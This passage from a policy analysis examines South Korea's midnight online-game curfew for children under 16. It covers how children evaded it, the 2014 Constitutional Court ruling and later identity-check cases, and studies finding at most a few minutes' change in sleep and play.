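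The Youth Protection Act is much stricter about age checks in its other chapters. Anyone who sells media classed as harmful to juveniles must verify the buyer's age and identity. Sellers of alcohol and tobacco must verify age, and the owner of an adults-only business may ask for an identity card and turn away a customer who has none. If a juvenile lies about his age to get cigarettes or enter such a place, officials must notify his parents and may tell his school. The curfew article doesn't require age checks, and the article on notifying parents doesn't apply to it. Part of the reason is surely that a game company in 2011 couldn't see its customers the way a shopkeeper can.

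### What Thailand had already learned

The Assembly could have learned about the risk of borrowed identities from Thailand's earlier shutdown, which required adults to prove their age. According to Kim and colleagues, an adult who wanted to play after 10 p.m. took an identity card and a photograph to a post office, which passed the details to the game companies. The companies then issued a new login for late play. They still struggled to authenticate users, and teenagers easily got in with other people's identification. Critics said the system existed in name only.

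The Thai government then gave up on blocking game servers and instead barred adolescents from internet cafés after 10 p.m., where owners can see who comes in. Hanoi also regulated cafés, ordering them to stop offering games between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. starting in March 2011. That made sense in Vietnam, where a survey of 370,390 students found that 82 percent played in internet cafés between one and six times a week. It would have done less in South Korea, where café hours for minors were already limited and many homes had fast connections.

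Thailand's scheme was only a recommendation, so its failure does not prove that a compulsory one would fail. But the weakness in authentication had little to do with whether companies had to take part, and South Korea's criminal penalties did not fix it.

### Offline games, phones and foreign servers

A child without access to an adult's account could play something that the curfew did not cover. According to TechSpot's report of the panel, these children played offline games during the six hours. Most online games outside the multiplayer-only genres had an offline part, and there were plenty of single-player titles. Offline play was a poorer substitute for a child whose friends were all online, which supporters could count as a gain, but it did not give the child more sleep.

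Phones became a much bigger exception. Mielewczyk cites a 2021 study by Son Hyeorim, which found that young people's preferences shifted from computer games to mobile games. Son inferred that extending the curfew to phones would plausibly have moved them again, to other kinds of games and media. It's hard to say how much of the shift the curfew caused, because mobile games were already growing quickly in 2010 and 2011, before it started, and also grew in countries that never had one. The safer conclusion is that the curfew covered a shrinking share of what children played, whether or not it pushed any of them to their phones.

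Foreign servers were another gap, partly because of how the Act defined a "provider". For the curfew, the word meant a company that had registered as a telecommunications business in South Korea, or that the law treated as registered. A publisher with no Korean business could serve a Korean child at any hour with little to fear, as critics had pointed out before the vote. Using foreign accounts was already ordinary and took no unusual skill. According to Caoili's round-up, iPhone owners had bought games through accounts registered in another country before Apple opened its Korean games section.

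The scale is unknown here too, and the language barrier and slow connections must have put many children off. But the curfew clearly treated foreign companies very unevenly. Sony and Microsoft, which had customers and obligations in Korea, turned away more children than the law required, while a company with no presence there could ignore the curfew.

### Playing at other hours

A child could also obey the curfew and play just as much in the afternoon. The Act defined game addiction by "excessive use", and if that means long use, a limit on total hours would address it better than a ban on certain hours. Kim and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that playing when most people are asleep is excessive in itself, and that a Korean schoolchild with evening lessons had little other time to play for long.

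Some later research suggests that children played at other times instead. Mielewczyk describes one study in which the heaviest young players moved their gaming from night to day and slept less, and another in which night-time play fell while total play hardly changed.

The curfew had two aims, protecting sleep and preventing addiction, and whether a child who moves his gaming from one in the morning to five in the afternoon has got round it depends on which aim is used to judge it. The curfew has protected his sleep, provided he then goes to bed, but it has failed as a measure against addiction, because he plays as much as ever. The drafters used a single rule about hours for both aims, although only sleep had much to do with the time of day.

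### The case for a limit that leaks

Supporters never claimed that the curfew would stop every child. They argued, as Kim and colleagues set out, that some minors get round every age limit. Minors also used other people's identities to get into adult websites and to play games above their age rating, and nobody proposed to abolish those limits. Supporters thought the answer to borrowed identities was to check identities more thoroughly. Meanwhile, the curfew made late play less convenient, because a child under 16 first had to obtain somebody else's details, and it let children know that late play was against the law. Kim and colleagues thought that this knowledge would weigh on a child's conscience.

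The argument about inconvenience is generally sound, since plenty of 15-year-olds who could get beer do not bother. The study in which night-time play fell is some evidence that the curfew also put off a number of children. But a 15-year-old who wants beer has to find a willing adult or a careless shop every time, whereas a child needed to get an adult's game account only once to play every night. The curfew added no inconvenience for children who already had such an account. It presumably stopped those who had registered honestly or did not much care, while the heavy players who had prompted the law had the most reason to get an adult's account.

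The argument from conscience is weaker because the curfew placed no duty on children. Using another person's registration number might have been an offence under a different law, but a child playing on his father's account with his father's permission had little to feel guilty about.

Kim and colleagues also rely on the case of that father when they argue that the curfew restricted families no more than necessary, since parents could still let a child play at night by lending their own login. On this view, the loophole leaves the decision with the parent. But they also propose stricter identity checks to prevent evasion, and a check strict enough to stop a son from secretly using his father's account would also stop the father from lending it. The government would have had to decide whether it wanted parents to have that choice, which the Game Time Selection System offered openly. Removing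 the choice would have required companies to check who was playing throughout the night, which would have reduced every adult player's privacy. The identity checks that companies did impose have had to survive constitutional challenges.

Kim and colleagues argue that children under 16 would not easily find a replacement for real-time games, and that any who did would at least not be addicted to games. The growth of phone games undermined the first claim by giving children a replacement that was itself a game.

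The closer people were to the evasion, the less likely they were to think the curfew worked. In a survey by the Korean Women's Association for Communication Studies, 72.3 percent of teachers, 61.8 percent of parents and 45.3 percent of juveniles thought it was effective or very effective in preventing game addiction. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure anyone's play. Juveniles knew best what their friends did after midnight, and fewer than half of them thought the curfew worked, although 45 percent is more than one would expect if every child had an easy way round it.

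### Australia's under-16 limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from holding accounts. As in South Korea, the duty falls on companies, parents cannot waive the rule, and neither they nor their children face a penalty. But the maximum penalty for companies is 49.5 million Australian dollars, compared with 10 million won for a breach of the curfew. Companies can also estimate age from a user's face or behaviour on the service, instead of relying only on a number typed at registration. This gives them some chance of detecting a 13-year-old who is registered as an adult.

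The first official figures came in January 2026, when Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, nearly two for each of the country's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. The companies clearly acted on a large scale, and the figure is much firmer than anything from the This Is Game panel. But it is a count of accounts, and some children had several while others had abandoned theirs. It does not measure how many children opened a new account with a false age or carried on using a parent's.

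The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said at the same time that downloads of alternative apps had jumped when the limit began but use of them had not. That is mildly encouraging, though it covers only about five weeks, which included the Australian summer holidays. South Korea's experience with phones suggests watching for longer, because a substitute can take years to grow. Australia's limit also left out online games and messaging services, where a teenager who has lost a social media account can most easily find the same friends.

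## Testing the law against rights: the Constitutional Court ruling of 2014

By early November 2011, more than two weeks before the curfew began, a civic group called Cultural Action had asked the Constitutional Court to strike it down. Caoili reported that the group acted for a number of students and their parents. The Korea Association of the Game Industry filed a second complaint on behalf of the companies. The Court joined the cases and upheld the curfew by seven votes to two on 24 April 2014, almost two and a half years after it began. According to The Asia Business Daily, the Court needs six votes to declare a law unconstitutional, so the complainants were four short.

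### Three rights

The curfew placed a duty on companies, but it also stopped children from playing for six hours a night and took that decision away from their parents. The complaints therefore relied on three rights, only one of which the Constitution states explicitly. Kim and colleagues trace each right to its source.

Companies had the clearest claim in the constitutional text, because Article 15 guarantees freedom of occupation, which covers both the choice of a business and how it is run. No article mentions a parent's right to raise children, but the Court had recognised one in April 2000, drawing on the provisions about family life, human dignity and unlisted rights. A child's freedom to play games comes from the right to pursue happiness in Article 10, which protects a person's choice of hobbies and way of life. The Court accepted in 2014 that young people had this freedom, so the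 government had to justify restricting it.

The constitution's text also supported the government. Article 34 requires the state to adopt policies for the welfare of the young, and Kim and colleagues add the equal right to education in Article 31, arguing that a child who plays until dawn cannot learn much at school.

In public, the game companies talked more about parents' rights than their own. Digital Media Wire's *korea slaps curfew on gamers* (2011) quotes the industry association's complaint that the curfew "allows the government to rule over families". The association also objected that ministers treated game publishers like drug makers. Lee Byung-chan, a lawyer in the case, told the NZ Herald that there was "a huge prejudice that gaming is harmful". The companies' commercial interest in late-night play made them awkward advocates for family autonomy, but it did not weaken the argument.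 Cultural Action's complaint made the same argument on behalf of parents.

### The four steps

Korean judges decide whether a law restricts a right too much by applying a proportionality test, known as the rule against excessive restriction. The law must have a legitimate aim and use suitable means to reach it. There must be no less restrictive means that would work as well, and the public benefit must outweigh the private loss. A law that fails any of these steps is unconstitutional.

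Kim and colleagues apply all four steps of the test to the curfew and conclude that it passes each one. Their paper came out a year after the ruling but treats the case as still pending, so the reasoning is theirs and not the Court's. The most useful judicial answer on the other side is a dissent from November 2025, which Open Net Korea summarises. It concerned compulsory identity checks for online games rather than the curfew, but the checks had the same aim and the dissent follows the same test.

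**Legitimate aim.** The 2014 majority accepted that game addiction damages health and that the state may act to prevent it. Kim and colleagues also cite effects on sleep, schooling, quarrels at home and the labour supply, arguing that the healthy growth of young people is a matter of national interest in a country with very few births. Opponents had cited a June 2011 ruling in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent games to minors, partly because nobody had shown a clear connection between the games and aggression. Kim and colleagues argue that the case does not apply because California regulated content, while Korea regulated hours.

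That answers only half of the American precedent, which also relied on the lack of proof of harm. According to the 2025 dissent, similarly, play is free by its nature, and preventing excessive gaming cannot be a legitimate public aim while it is unclear whether gaming directly causes the harms attributed to it. This seems too strict. Governments often act on risks before the causes are settled, and a court that forbade this would strike down a good deal of ordinary health law. The objection also doesn't affect the curfew's other aim, making sure children sleep, which can be justified without a theory of addiction.

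**Suitable means.** Global Voices reported that the majority considered online games more addictive than other games because players interact with each other, which led children to play for long hours. This reasoning supported applying the curfew to online games. It also defeated a separate complaint that the curfew discriminated against online game companies.

Kim and colleagues argue that the surest way to prevent any addiction is to cut off access to its object, and that people have less self-control late at night. They cite an estimate, from a cost-benefit study commissioned by the Gender Equality Ministry, that the curfew could secure proper sleep for at least 40 percent of addicted children under 16. The estimate holds only if children who cannot play go to bed, which was in doubt. Kim and colleagues also write that a method need not be the most rational or efficient one to pass this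 step, because the legislature may choose among suitable methods.

The 2025 dissent instead attributes excessive gaming to a mixture of personal, psychological and environmental causes, and favours education, counselling and better leisure opportunities over simple limits on use. This is plausible as a claim about policy but weaker as a reason to strike down a law, because at this step a limit only has to be of some help, even if counselling would help more.

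**Least restriction.** The majority thought the curfew was not an overreaction, given how popular and addictive online games were and how poorly children controlled their own playing time. Kim and colleagues note that the rule covered only one age group, one kind of game and six hours a night. But they mainly argue that the opt-in Game Time Selection System would not have been enough, because self-control by children, parents and companies had reached its limit and outside compulsion was the most effective method left.

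The majority's best argument is that an opt-in system would mostly have served the families who needed it least. According to the National Information Society Agency's 2011 survey, addiction rates were relatively high among children in low-income, single-parent, multicultural and two-earner families. Parents in those homes had the least time to supervise their children and were the least likely to know about the opt-in system or apply for it.

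But the comparison leaves out an obvious middle course. The law could have blocked night-time play by default for every child under 16 and let parents lift the block. Overstretched families would have had the same protection as under the curfew, and parents who disagreed with it could have decided for themselves. In September 2014, less than five months after the ruling, the government moved to allow parental exemptions of this kind. This suggests that the curfew was weakest on the least-restriction step, though it does not prove the majority wrong, since judges need not strike down a law whenever a milder one is conceivable.

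The 2025 dissent also proposed milder versions of the identity check, either confirming only a name and age or requiring checks only for games where there is a demonstrated need to protect the young. It argued that, except for media classed as harmful to minors, the Youth Protection Act leaves suitable media use to the voluntary efforts of young people, their guardians and businesses. The curfew was hard to fit into that scheme because it applied at midnight to games the state had rated fit for children.

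On the balance of interests, the majority held that parents' rights are not absolute and that the state may step in where a child is at risk. Kim and colleagues weigh healthy growth, which the Constitution requires the state to promote, against six hours without one kind of entertainment, and conclude that healthy growth matters far more. They cite a 2008 estimate by the Ministry of Health and Welfare that young people's excessive gaming and internet use cost society at least 508.2 billion won. Like the Gender Equality Ministry's estimates, this figure covers the whole problem, not just the part a curfew could remove.

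The court argued that the curfew placed little burden on game companies because they already checked ages for other purposes. It added that if the curfew did cost the industry a great deal, this would prove how grave the risk to children was. By that reasoning, no loss could ever count against the law. *A study on forced shutdown system and trends in legislation* (2015), a Korean law article, claims a large loss, with the domestic game market shrinking by about a trillion won after the curfew began. The curfew can hardly explain much of that drop, since young players spent little and the curfew applied only at night.

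In defending the curfew, Kim and colleagues say that it restricted little because it covered the hours when online games are least used. They also say that it was needed because adolescents mostly play late at night, though in the survey they cite only about one in ten of the younger children did so. The more children played after midnight, the more the curfew could achieve, but the more it also restricted. It could still be justified on balance, because an hour of a child's sleep may well be worth more than an hour of play, but a single estimate of how many children were up cannot support both a small restriction and a large benefit.

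### The argument over paternalism

The ruling drew a lot of mockery. Global Voices collected posts asking whether fried chicken would be restricted next because it is addictive, and why private cram schools could keep teenagers up late when games could not. The question about cram schools is a serious one, because if the state wanted to protect teenagers' sleep, it should also have been concerned about them studying until midnight. Teenagers also had no more choice about their lessons than about their supposed addiction.

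Within months of the judgment, the legal scholar Hwang (황, 2014) criticized it in *Youth Protection and Limit of State Paternalism*. He thinks the curfew came from premodern thinking, statism and administrative opportunism, and that the Court failed to see this. He objects that the justices treated young people as things to protect rather than as holders of rights, misunderstood family autonomy, and set no limit on how far the state may go in protecting the young from themselves. He also invokes the principle of the culture state, a Korean constitutional doctrine that, on his reading, limits the state's role in cultural life. His more technical criticisms are that the Court did not consider youth protection law as a whole, and that it misunderstood the internet when it chose which groups to compare in deciding whether the law treated people equally.

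Hwang's objection about family autonomy is hard to answer, and it is separate from the one about children's rights. Someone who thinks a 12-year-old shouldn't choose their own bedtime can still ask why the National Assembly should choose it instead of the child's mother. The curfew's defenders reply that some mothers had tried and failed to enforce a bedtime, and that the curfew backed up their authority. But for a mother who was willing to let her son play in a tournament on a Friday night, it replaced her judgment with the state's. Kim and colleagues describe the curfew as supplementing the parents' right, which is true only of parents who agreed with it.

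Hwang's objection that the Court saw children as mere objects of protection goes a little far, since the majority did recognise a young person's right to play. But the justices relied on the same premise, that minors lack self-control, to find the rule necessary, to justify making it compulsory and to give little weight to what children lost. Neither the Court nor the law distinguished between a child of 8 and one of 15. A drafter could address Hwang's objection by loosening the restriction with age or giving older teenagers some say in it.

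### Lawful and useful

The justices upheld the curfew by 7 to 2 without deciding whether it worked. The reasons that Global Voices reported concern the nature of online games and of children, and none is a measurement of how anyone's sleep or play had changed since November 2011. At the suitability step, which requires only that a measure could contribute to its aim, the majority left the choice of means to the legislature.

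A law can pass the suitability test without working in practice. In 2012 the Court reviewed a rule requiring people to verify their identity before posting on large websites. It held that the rule was a suitable way to discourage abuse, then noted research showing no significant fall in abuse. A court victory therefore doesn't give legislators evidence that a law worked.

By 2021, according to the Korea Economic Institute, public discussion had given new weight to teenagers' self-determination and to parents' right to set their own rules, and two ministries had changed sides. The Court had found much the same arguments insufficient in 2014. But because the Constitution permitted the curfew without requiring it, ministers could still accept them as reasons to end it.

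### Identity checks before the same court

In the 2012 case, the Court applied the same four steps to another reactive law and reached the opposite result. Around 2005, anonymous posters had exposed the identities of several people and viciously attacked them. The Assembly responded in January 2007 by requiring large websites to verify users before they could post. The number of websites covered rose from 35 in 2007 to 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users. Three people who could not comment anonymously on YouTube and two Korean news sites complained to the Court, as did an online news publisher.

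On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the real-name rule. It accepted the rule's aim and means but found that less restrictive measures were available. The police could trace offenders through internet addresses, websites could remove or block illegal posts, and courts could punish the authors or award damages. The justices conceded that somebody using another person's computer might escape tracing, but said that somebody using another person's name and number could escape the real-name rule just as easily. Websites also had to keep identity data until six months after a post came down, so they had to keep it indefinitely if the post stayed up.

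In balancing the interests, the justices considered the effects of the real-name rule. Users were moving to foreign sites and to social networks on their phones, neither of which the rule covered. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident registration number could not post at all. The regulator's own research had found no evidence of a significant drop in defamation and insults. JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012) highlighted both this lack of effect and the finding of prior restraint.

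Nearly all of these defects had a counterpart in the curfew, which children could avoid with a parent's account, a phone or a foreign server. The rulings probably differed for two reasons. First, the real-name rule restricted speech, and the Court said that a prior restraint on speech needs a clear showing of public benefit. The right to play games derives from a general freedom to pursue happiness, and the Court seems to have required less justification for restricting that freedom for children. Second, the Court had more evidence against the real-name rule, which had been running for five years, and the government itself had supplied the unfavourable research.

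Later cases mostly fit this division between speech and the protection of minors, as the list shows.

| Decision | Where the law required an identity check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | Posting on large websites | Struck down unanimously |
| March 2015 | Online material classed as harmful to juveniles | Upheld, one dissent |
| 2015 | Registering for online games | Upheld |
| January 2021 | Posting for or against candidates on news sites during campaigns | Struck down |
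| December 2022 | Posting on public institutions' message boards | Upheld, four dissents |
| November 2025 | Registering for online games | Upheld, with a dissent |

The exception is the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022). The case concerned speech, but the majority stressed that the rule applied only to boards run by public bodies. Four justices dissented, two short of the six needed to strike down a law.

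The November 2025 case came almost four years after the curfew ended, when the game industry statute still required everyone who signed up for an online game, adults included, to verify their identity. The majority reasoned that age-based protections cannot work unless companies know users' ages, that companies have no practical way to learn them online without identity checks, and that a single check at registration is not a substantial barrier. It also relied on the World Health Organization's 2019 classification of gaming disorder as a disease, and on research suggesting that virtual reality may absorb minors even more than older games do.

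Because companies check only once, children can play on adults' accounts, but checking at every login would impose the barrier that the majority said was missing. In the reasoning that Open Net Korea quotes, the justices counted the light burden in the rule's favour but did not weigh the loss of protection against it.

Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, objects that the checks threaten the whole population's privacy in order to regulate children. It also thinks the statute defines games so broadly that it is hard to say why Instagram or Netflix should be excluded. Its claim that no country legally defines and regulates games as such is wrong, or at least badly overstated, because China has restricted playing time in online games for years. The privacy objection is much stronger. According to the 2025 dissent, verification opens the way to surveillance, the agencies holding the data could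 leak it, and some people cannot play because they cannot use any of the approved methods. The Court gave weight to all three concerns in 2012, in a ruling on speech. Open Net Korea argues that games are now places where young people talk, organise and express themselves. If the Court ever accepts that, it will find it difficult to justify the difference between its rulings on games and its rulings on speech.

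## Measuring the effect: what studies found about sleep and play

The Constitutional Court upheld the curfew in 2014 without examining whether children were sleeping longer. Several groups of researchers studied this, mostly using annual surveys that public bodies ran for other purposes. They found changes of a few minutes a day at most, and disagreed about whether even those were real.

### Comparing younger and older teenagers

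A simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the curfew's effect, because other things also changed for Korean teenagers after November 2011. Smartphones were spreading quickly, and a 14-year-old who spent longer online in 2012 than in 2011 might have spent longer still without the law. The better studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a law with the change in a similar unaffected group. This method suits the curfew because the law stopped applying at a fixed age, so older teenagers can serve as the comparison group.

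Suppose, using invented figures, that the average under-16 spent 80 minutes a day online in 2011 and 84 in 2012, while the average for older teenagers, whom the curfew didn't cover, rose from 90 minutes to 98. Whatever caused the older group's increase presumably affected the younger group equally, so the under-16s would have gained 8 minutes without the curfew. They gained only 4, so the estimated effect is (84 − 80) − (98 − 90) = −4, or 4 minutes less a day, even though their time online rose. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the two groups' time online would have changed by different amounts anyway, the method counts the difference as an effect of the law.

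*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used data from the Korea Youth Risk Behavior Web-based Survey, an annual health questionnaire for secondary-school students. The study covered about 244,000 responses from 2011 to 2015, some 142,000 of them from students aged 15 or under, and estimated the curfew's effect on daily internet use separately for each year.

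| Survey year | Effect on under-16s' daily internet use | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −3.6 minutes | 0.001 | −5.8 to −1.5 |
| 2013 | −3.2 minutes | 0.011 | −5.7 to −0.7 |
| 2014 | −1.1 minutes | 0.384 | −3.7 to +1.4 |
| 2015 | +2.2 minutes | 0.107 | −0.5 to +4.9 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the curfew had done nothing. The ranges are calculated from the estimates and p-values. In the first two years, under-16s spent about three and a half minutes less online than the older group's trend would predict, and by 2015 the difference had vanished or possibly reversed. The fading is a little less certain than the p-values suggest, because the 2014 range still includes a fall as large as the one in 2012, though the 2015 range does not. Choi and colleagues found no change in internet addiction or hours of sleep, and called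 the effect on internet use practically insignificant.

Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, used only the 2011 and 2012 rounds of the same survey. They found that the curfew lengthened sleep by 1.5 minutes and lowered the predicted chance of internet addiction by 0.7 percentage points. Contrary to the law's aim, it also raised the chance of being in a high-ranked group of internet users by 1.6 points. They considered the net effect statistically significant but too small to make a convincing case for the policy.

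The two papers disagree slightly about sleep. Students in Seoul slept about 6 hours and 16 minutes a night in this period, so an extra 1.5 minutes is an increase of 0.4 percent, too small for a parent to notice.

If about 700,000 South Koreans were born in each year, some two million were aged 13 to 15, and sparing 0.7 percent of them an addiction would help roughly 15,000 children. A cheap law that did that would be worth having. But Choi and colleagues found no such change using three more years of the same survey, so the evidence for a benefit of that size is weak. In *A Study on the Effects of Internet Games Shutdown Policy in Korea*, Jeon concludes that a causal link between online games and addiction is hard to prove, and that a shutdown alone can't prevent addiction. Jeon worked at the National Information Society Agency, whose counts of addicted teenagers had helped to make the case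 for the law.

### The most the curfew could have done

Even a curfew that nobody evaded could have added very little to the average child's sleep, since most children were not playing games after midnight. The largest possible gain is a product of three numbers:

average gain = share of children playing after midnight × minutes each of them played × fraction of those minutes that became sleep

If 5 percent of under-16s played for an hour after midnight and slept for that hour instead, the group's average sleep would rise by 3 minutes (0.05 × 60). The actual gain would be smaller, because some children used a parent's account, switched to a phone or an offline game, or lay awake.

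The most important number is the share of children who played during the curfew hours, and estimates of it differ widely. The KOCCA survey figure of 10.2 percent for ages 9 to 14 is too high for this purpose because it includes play from 10 p.m. *Convergence study to improve a game regulation for youth* (Kim and Lee, 2015) used the Korea Media Panel, a yearly survey by the Korea Information Society Development Institute in which about 10,000 people keep a diary of their media use for three days. Only five of the under-16s studied, about 0.5 percent, recorded playing between midnight and 6 a.m.

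| Share playing after midnight | Minutes each | Largest possible average gain in sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent (Kim and Lee's diaries) | 60 | 0.3 minutes |
| 5 percent (assumed) | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 5 percent (assumed) | 120 | 6 minutes |
| 10.2 percent (KOCCA, from 10 p.m.) | 60 | 6.1 minutes |

The true share probably lies between the extremes. Children who secretly play at 2 a.m. may well leave it out of a diary their parents can read, and the diary study included children as young as 6, who are mostly asleep by then. The health survey covers only secondary-school students, who stay up later.

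The calculation is also a check on the published estimates. If 5 percent of children were playing after midnight, an average gain of 1.5 minutes of sleep is plausible, because each of them would have gained half an hour. If only 0.5 percent were, as the diaries suggest, each would have had to gain five of the six hours that the curfew covered. The average fall of 3.6 minutes in internet use is even harder to reconcile with the diaries, since each midnight player would have had to give up twelve hours of use in a six-hour window. Either many more children were up at midnight than the diaries show, or something other than the curfew produced part of these small effects.

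The ceiling also limits what a small average gain can prove. A gain of 1 or 2 minutes could mean that the law did nothing, or that it gave a few thousand sleepless children an extra hour a night and didn't affect anyone else. The Gender Equality Ministry's goal never required a large average gain. The hope in the study it commissioned was that 40 percent of addicted under-16s would get proper sleep. If one child in ten was addicted and proper sleep meant an extra hour, the average gain across all children would be 2.4 minutes. A fair test of the curfew has to look at the children who were playing at night, and few of the studies could identify them.

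### What happened to play

The health survey covered internet use in general, but Kim and Lee measured gaming specifically, comparing the diaries of the same 1,232 children in 2011 and 2012. Average play over three days fell from 109 minutes to 102 (p = 0.13), and they concluded that the curfew had made no significant difference.

A fall of 7.5 minutes over three days is 2.5 minutes a day, close to the drop in internet use that Choi and colleagues found significant a few years later. The health survey had a much larger sample and could detect a smaller change, so the two results can differ in significance while being similar in size.

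Neither figure can clearly be attributed to the curfew. Kim and Lee had no comparison group, so their 2.5 minutes includes any change in gaming that would have happened anyway as the children grew a year older. Their sample also doesn't quite match the under-16s the curfew covered, since its age breakdown lists 139 of the children as 16.

*A Study on the effect of the policy of online game shutdown* (Sung, 2014), from Seoul National University of Science and Technology, accounted for more influences on playing time. It included the curfew, the Game Time Selection System, parental control and the setting in which children played, and adjusted for age, gender, income, weekends and school holidays. Sung found that neither shutdown system affected how long young people played. Kim and Lee report that Sung used data from 2010 to 2012 from the institute that runs the media panel. The two studies'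 null results therefore come from closely related data and should count for less than results from two independent studies would.

A third source of data is KOCCA's surveys of game users from 2010 to 2013, which Park Moonsoo and colleagues used in a 2013 study described by Kim and Lee. The curfew reduced late-night play very slightly, but children played more at earlier hours and total play did not change. This is what one would expect if the law worked as written and children moved their play to earlier in the day. They may not have slept more, though, because in the similar study that Mielewczyk describes, children played less at night but did not sleep longer.

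The most often repeated figure is 0.3 percent, from a June 2019 report by the National Assembly's special committee on the fourth industrial revolution. Mielewczyk cites it as a reduction in playing time and as proof that the curfew failed, but he does not give the starting level, the age group or the hours of the day, and the figure's meaning depends on them. If total playing time fell by 0.3 percent, the curfew was close to useless. If the share of children playing after midnight fell by 0.3 percentage points, from the 0.5 percent that Kim and Lee found, the curfew stopped more than half of the children who had been playing then. The second reading is only a guess, though it would explain why the number is so small. Until somebody establishes which reading is correct, the figure is not evidence for either side.

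### The heaviest players

The curfew's supporters had worried mainly about children who played far too much, so the results for heavy players matter more than the averages. Kim and Lee's results for this group appear at first to show a large effect. Among the 480 children who played more than the average in 2011, play over three days fell by almost half, from 248 minutes in 2011 to 128 in 2012.

Most of this fall in play is probably regression to the mean. A group of children picked because they played a lot during three particular days in 2011 will include many who happened to have a big gaming weekend or were in the middle of a craze for one game. A year later, most of them will be nearer to average with or without the curfew. Kim and Lee wrote that they could not tell whether the curfew had caused the fall.

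If average gaming time fell from 248 minutes to 128 among 480 children and from 109 to 102 across the whole sample, it must have risen from about 21 minutes to about 84 among the other 752. The curfew can't have made light players quadruple their gaming, so both changes seem to reflect which children happened to be playing in the survey week. The same pattern appeared with the Game Time Selection System, whose "heavy" group fell from 238 minutes to 110 between 2012 and 2013, although very few families ever used the system.

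*Protecting Consumers from Themselves* (Jo, Sunder and colleagues, 2020) has the most careful design for this question. It uses individual records of play and spending, and combines difference-in-differences with regression discontinuity and propensity score matching. Regression discontinuity compares people just on either side of a cut-off, who should differ only in whether the rule applies to them. Propensity score matching pairs each affected player with an unaffected one who looked similar beforehand. Heavy players in both groups should drift back towards the average, so comparing them with each other removes most of the false effect in Kim and Lee's numbers.

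Jo and colleagues found that the restriction reduced play overall. The reduction was smaller for heavy gamers than for average ones, and the restriction increased play among the very heaviest. The researchers conclude that such laws may keep light gamers from starting to play excessively but do little to dissuade heavy ones.

The measured drop in play among light players may be overstated. If the records follow accounts, a child who switched to his mother's account would be counted as having stopped playing, and the estimated overall reduction would be too large. The result for the heaviest players is harder to explain by account switching, because that would lower their recorded play too.

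Two other studies are consistent with a law that reduced moderate use and left the heaviest use unchanged or increased it. Lee and colleagues found a rise of 1.6 points in the chance of being a high-ranked internet user. Mielewczyk reports from Hong Seonghyeop's 2017 study that the heaviest players lost sleep as their gaming moved into the day. One possible reason, which is conjecture, is that Korean pupils who game in the afternoon still have homework and evening lessons, and may finish them around midnight. Hong found no significant change in play or sleep for minors in general.

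The differences by sex also fit this picture. Choi and colleagues found stronger and longer-lasting falls in internet use among girls, students with low grades and students who took little exercise. Lee and colleagues also found a partial effect concentrated in girls. Boys and girls differ greatly in how much they play, and in Kim and Lee's analysis sex explained far more of the variation in playing time than any other factor. If the curfew mainly changed girls' behaviour, it was probably reaching casual players. Alternatively, the change in girls' internet use may have had a cause unrelated to games, perhaps messaging on phones, and been wrongly attributed to the curfew.

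Kim and Lee also compared the curfew with rules at home. About 44 percent of households limited children's gaming, most often by capping total time, while only about 10 percent installed blocking software. Among under-16s, playing time had a statistically significant link with home rules but not with the year the curfew took effect. Among under-18s, it had no significant link with either. Parents who set rules differ in other ways from parents who don't, so this is weak evidence that home rules work better than the curfew. The findings do suggest that many families were already limiting gaming themselves, which leaves a law less to add.

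### Could the surveys have missed something?

Difference-in-differences studies of the curfew rely on under-16s and older teenagers having followed the same trend before the law. Choi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both started with 2011, so each had only one round of the survey from before the curfew, which isn't enough to show a trend. Earlier rounds would have helped more than any number of extra respondents.

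Smartphones are the most likely reason the two age groups' internet use would have followed different paths without the curfew. If older teenagers got them first, their internet use would have jumped in 2012, making the under-16s look restrained by comparison. The younger group would then have caught up as they got phones too, and the apparent effect would have shrunk and reversed by 2015. Choi and colleagues found this sequence, but it would also appear if the curfew worked at first and children gradually learned to get around it. The yearly estimates can't separate the two explanations. The smartphone explanation is at least as plausible, given how many minutes the curfew would need to have taken from each midnight player to produce the 2012 drop.

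Older teenagers are also an imperfect comparison group because other restrictions, and the curfew itself, may have reduced their play. The opt-in Game Time Selection System covered everyone under 18 from January 2012, and Microsoft shut all Korean under-18s out of Xbox Live that November. A 16-year-old whose younger friends had been cut off at midnight may have logged off as well. These effects would make the curfew look weaker than it was, but the bias is probably modest, since few families used the opt-in system and few Koreans played on consoles.

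The health survey's measure of internet use includes messaging, videos and homework, so a child who stopped gaming at midnight and watched videos until two would count as unaffected. The studies of internet use therefore can't rule out a sizeable fall in gaming. This problem doesn't affect the findings on sleep, because the survey asked students directly when they went to bed and got up.

Students reported all of this themselves, and their bedtimes are approximate. Rounding alone would not bias the results, since it affects both age groups and both years. Bias would arise only if the curfew changed how under-16s answered, for instance by making them reluctant to admit staying up late. That would have made their sleep appear to increase, but the studies found almost no increase.

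Kang reported in *Minecraft Sparks Debate on 'Shutdown System' Abolition* that a KOCCA study had found no significant correlation between how long gamers slept and how long they played. Critics in 2021 took this as weakening the case for the curfew, but it shows less than they thought because a correlation across all gamers mixes children who play on Saturday afternoon with those who play at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, and only the second group loses sleep.

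Later school starts complicate only the 2015 data. In September 2014, Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, moved most of its schools to a 9 a.m. start, and *Do later school start times improve adolescents' sleep and substance use?* (2024) reports delays of 30 to 90 minutes in several regions in 2014 and 2015. At first, 94.5 percent of middle schools changed, compared with 67 percent of high schools. Middle-school pupils are mostly under 16, so the change would have made the younger group sleep longer for reasons unrelated to games.

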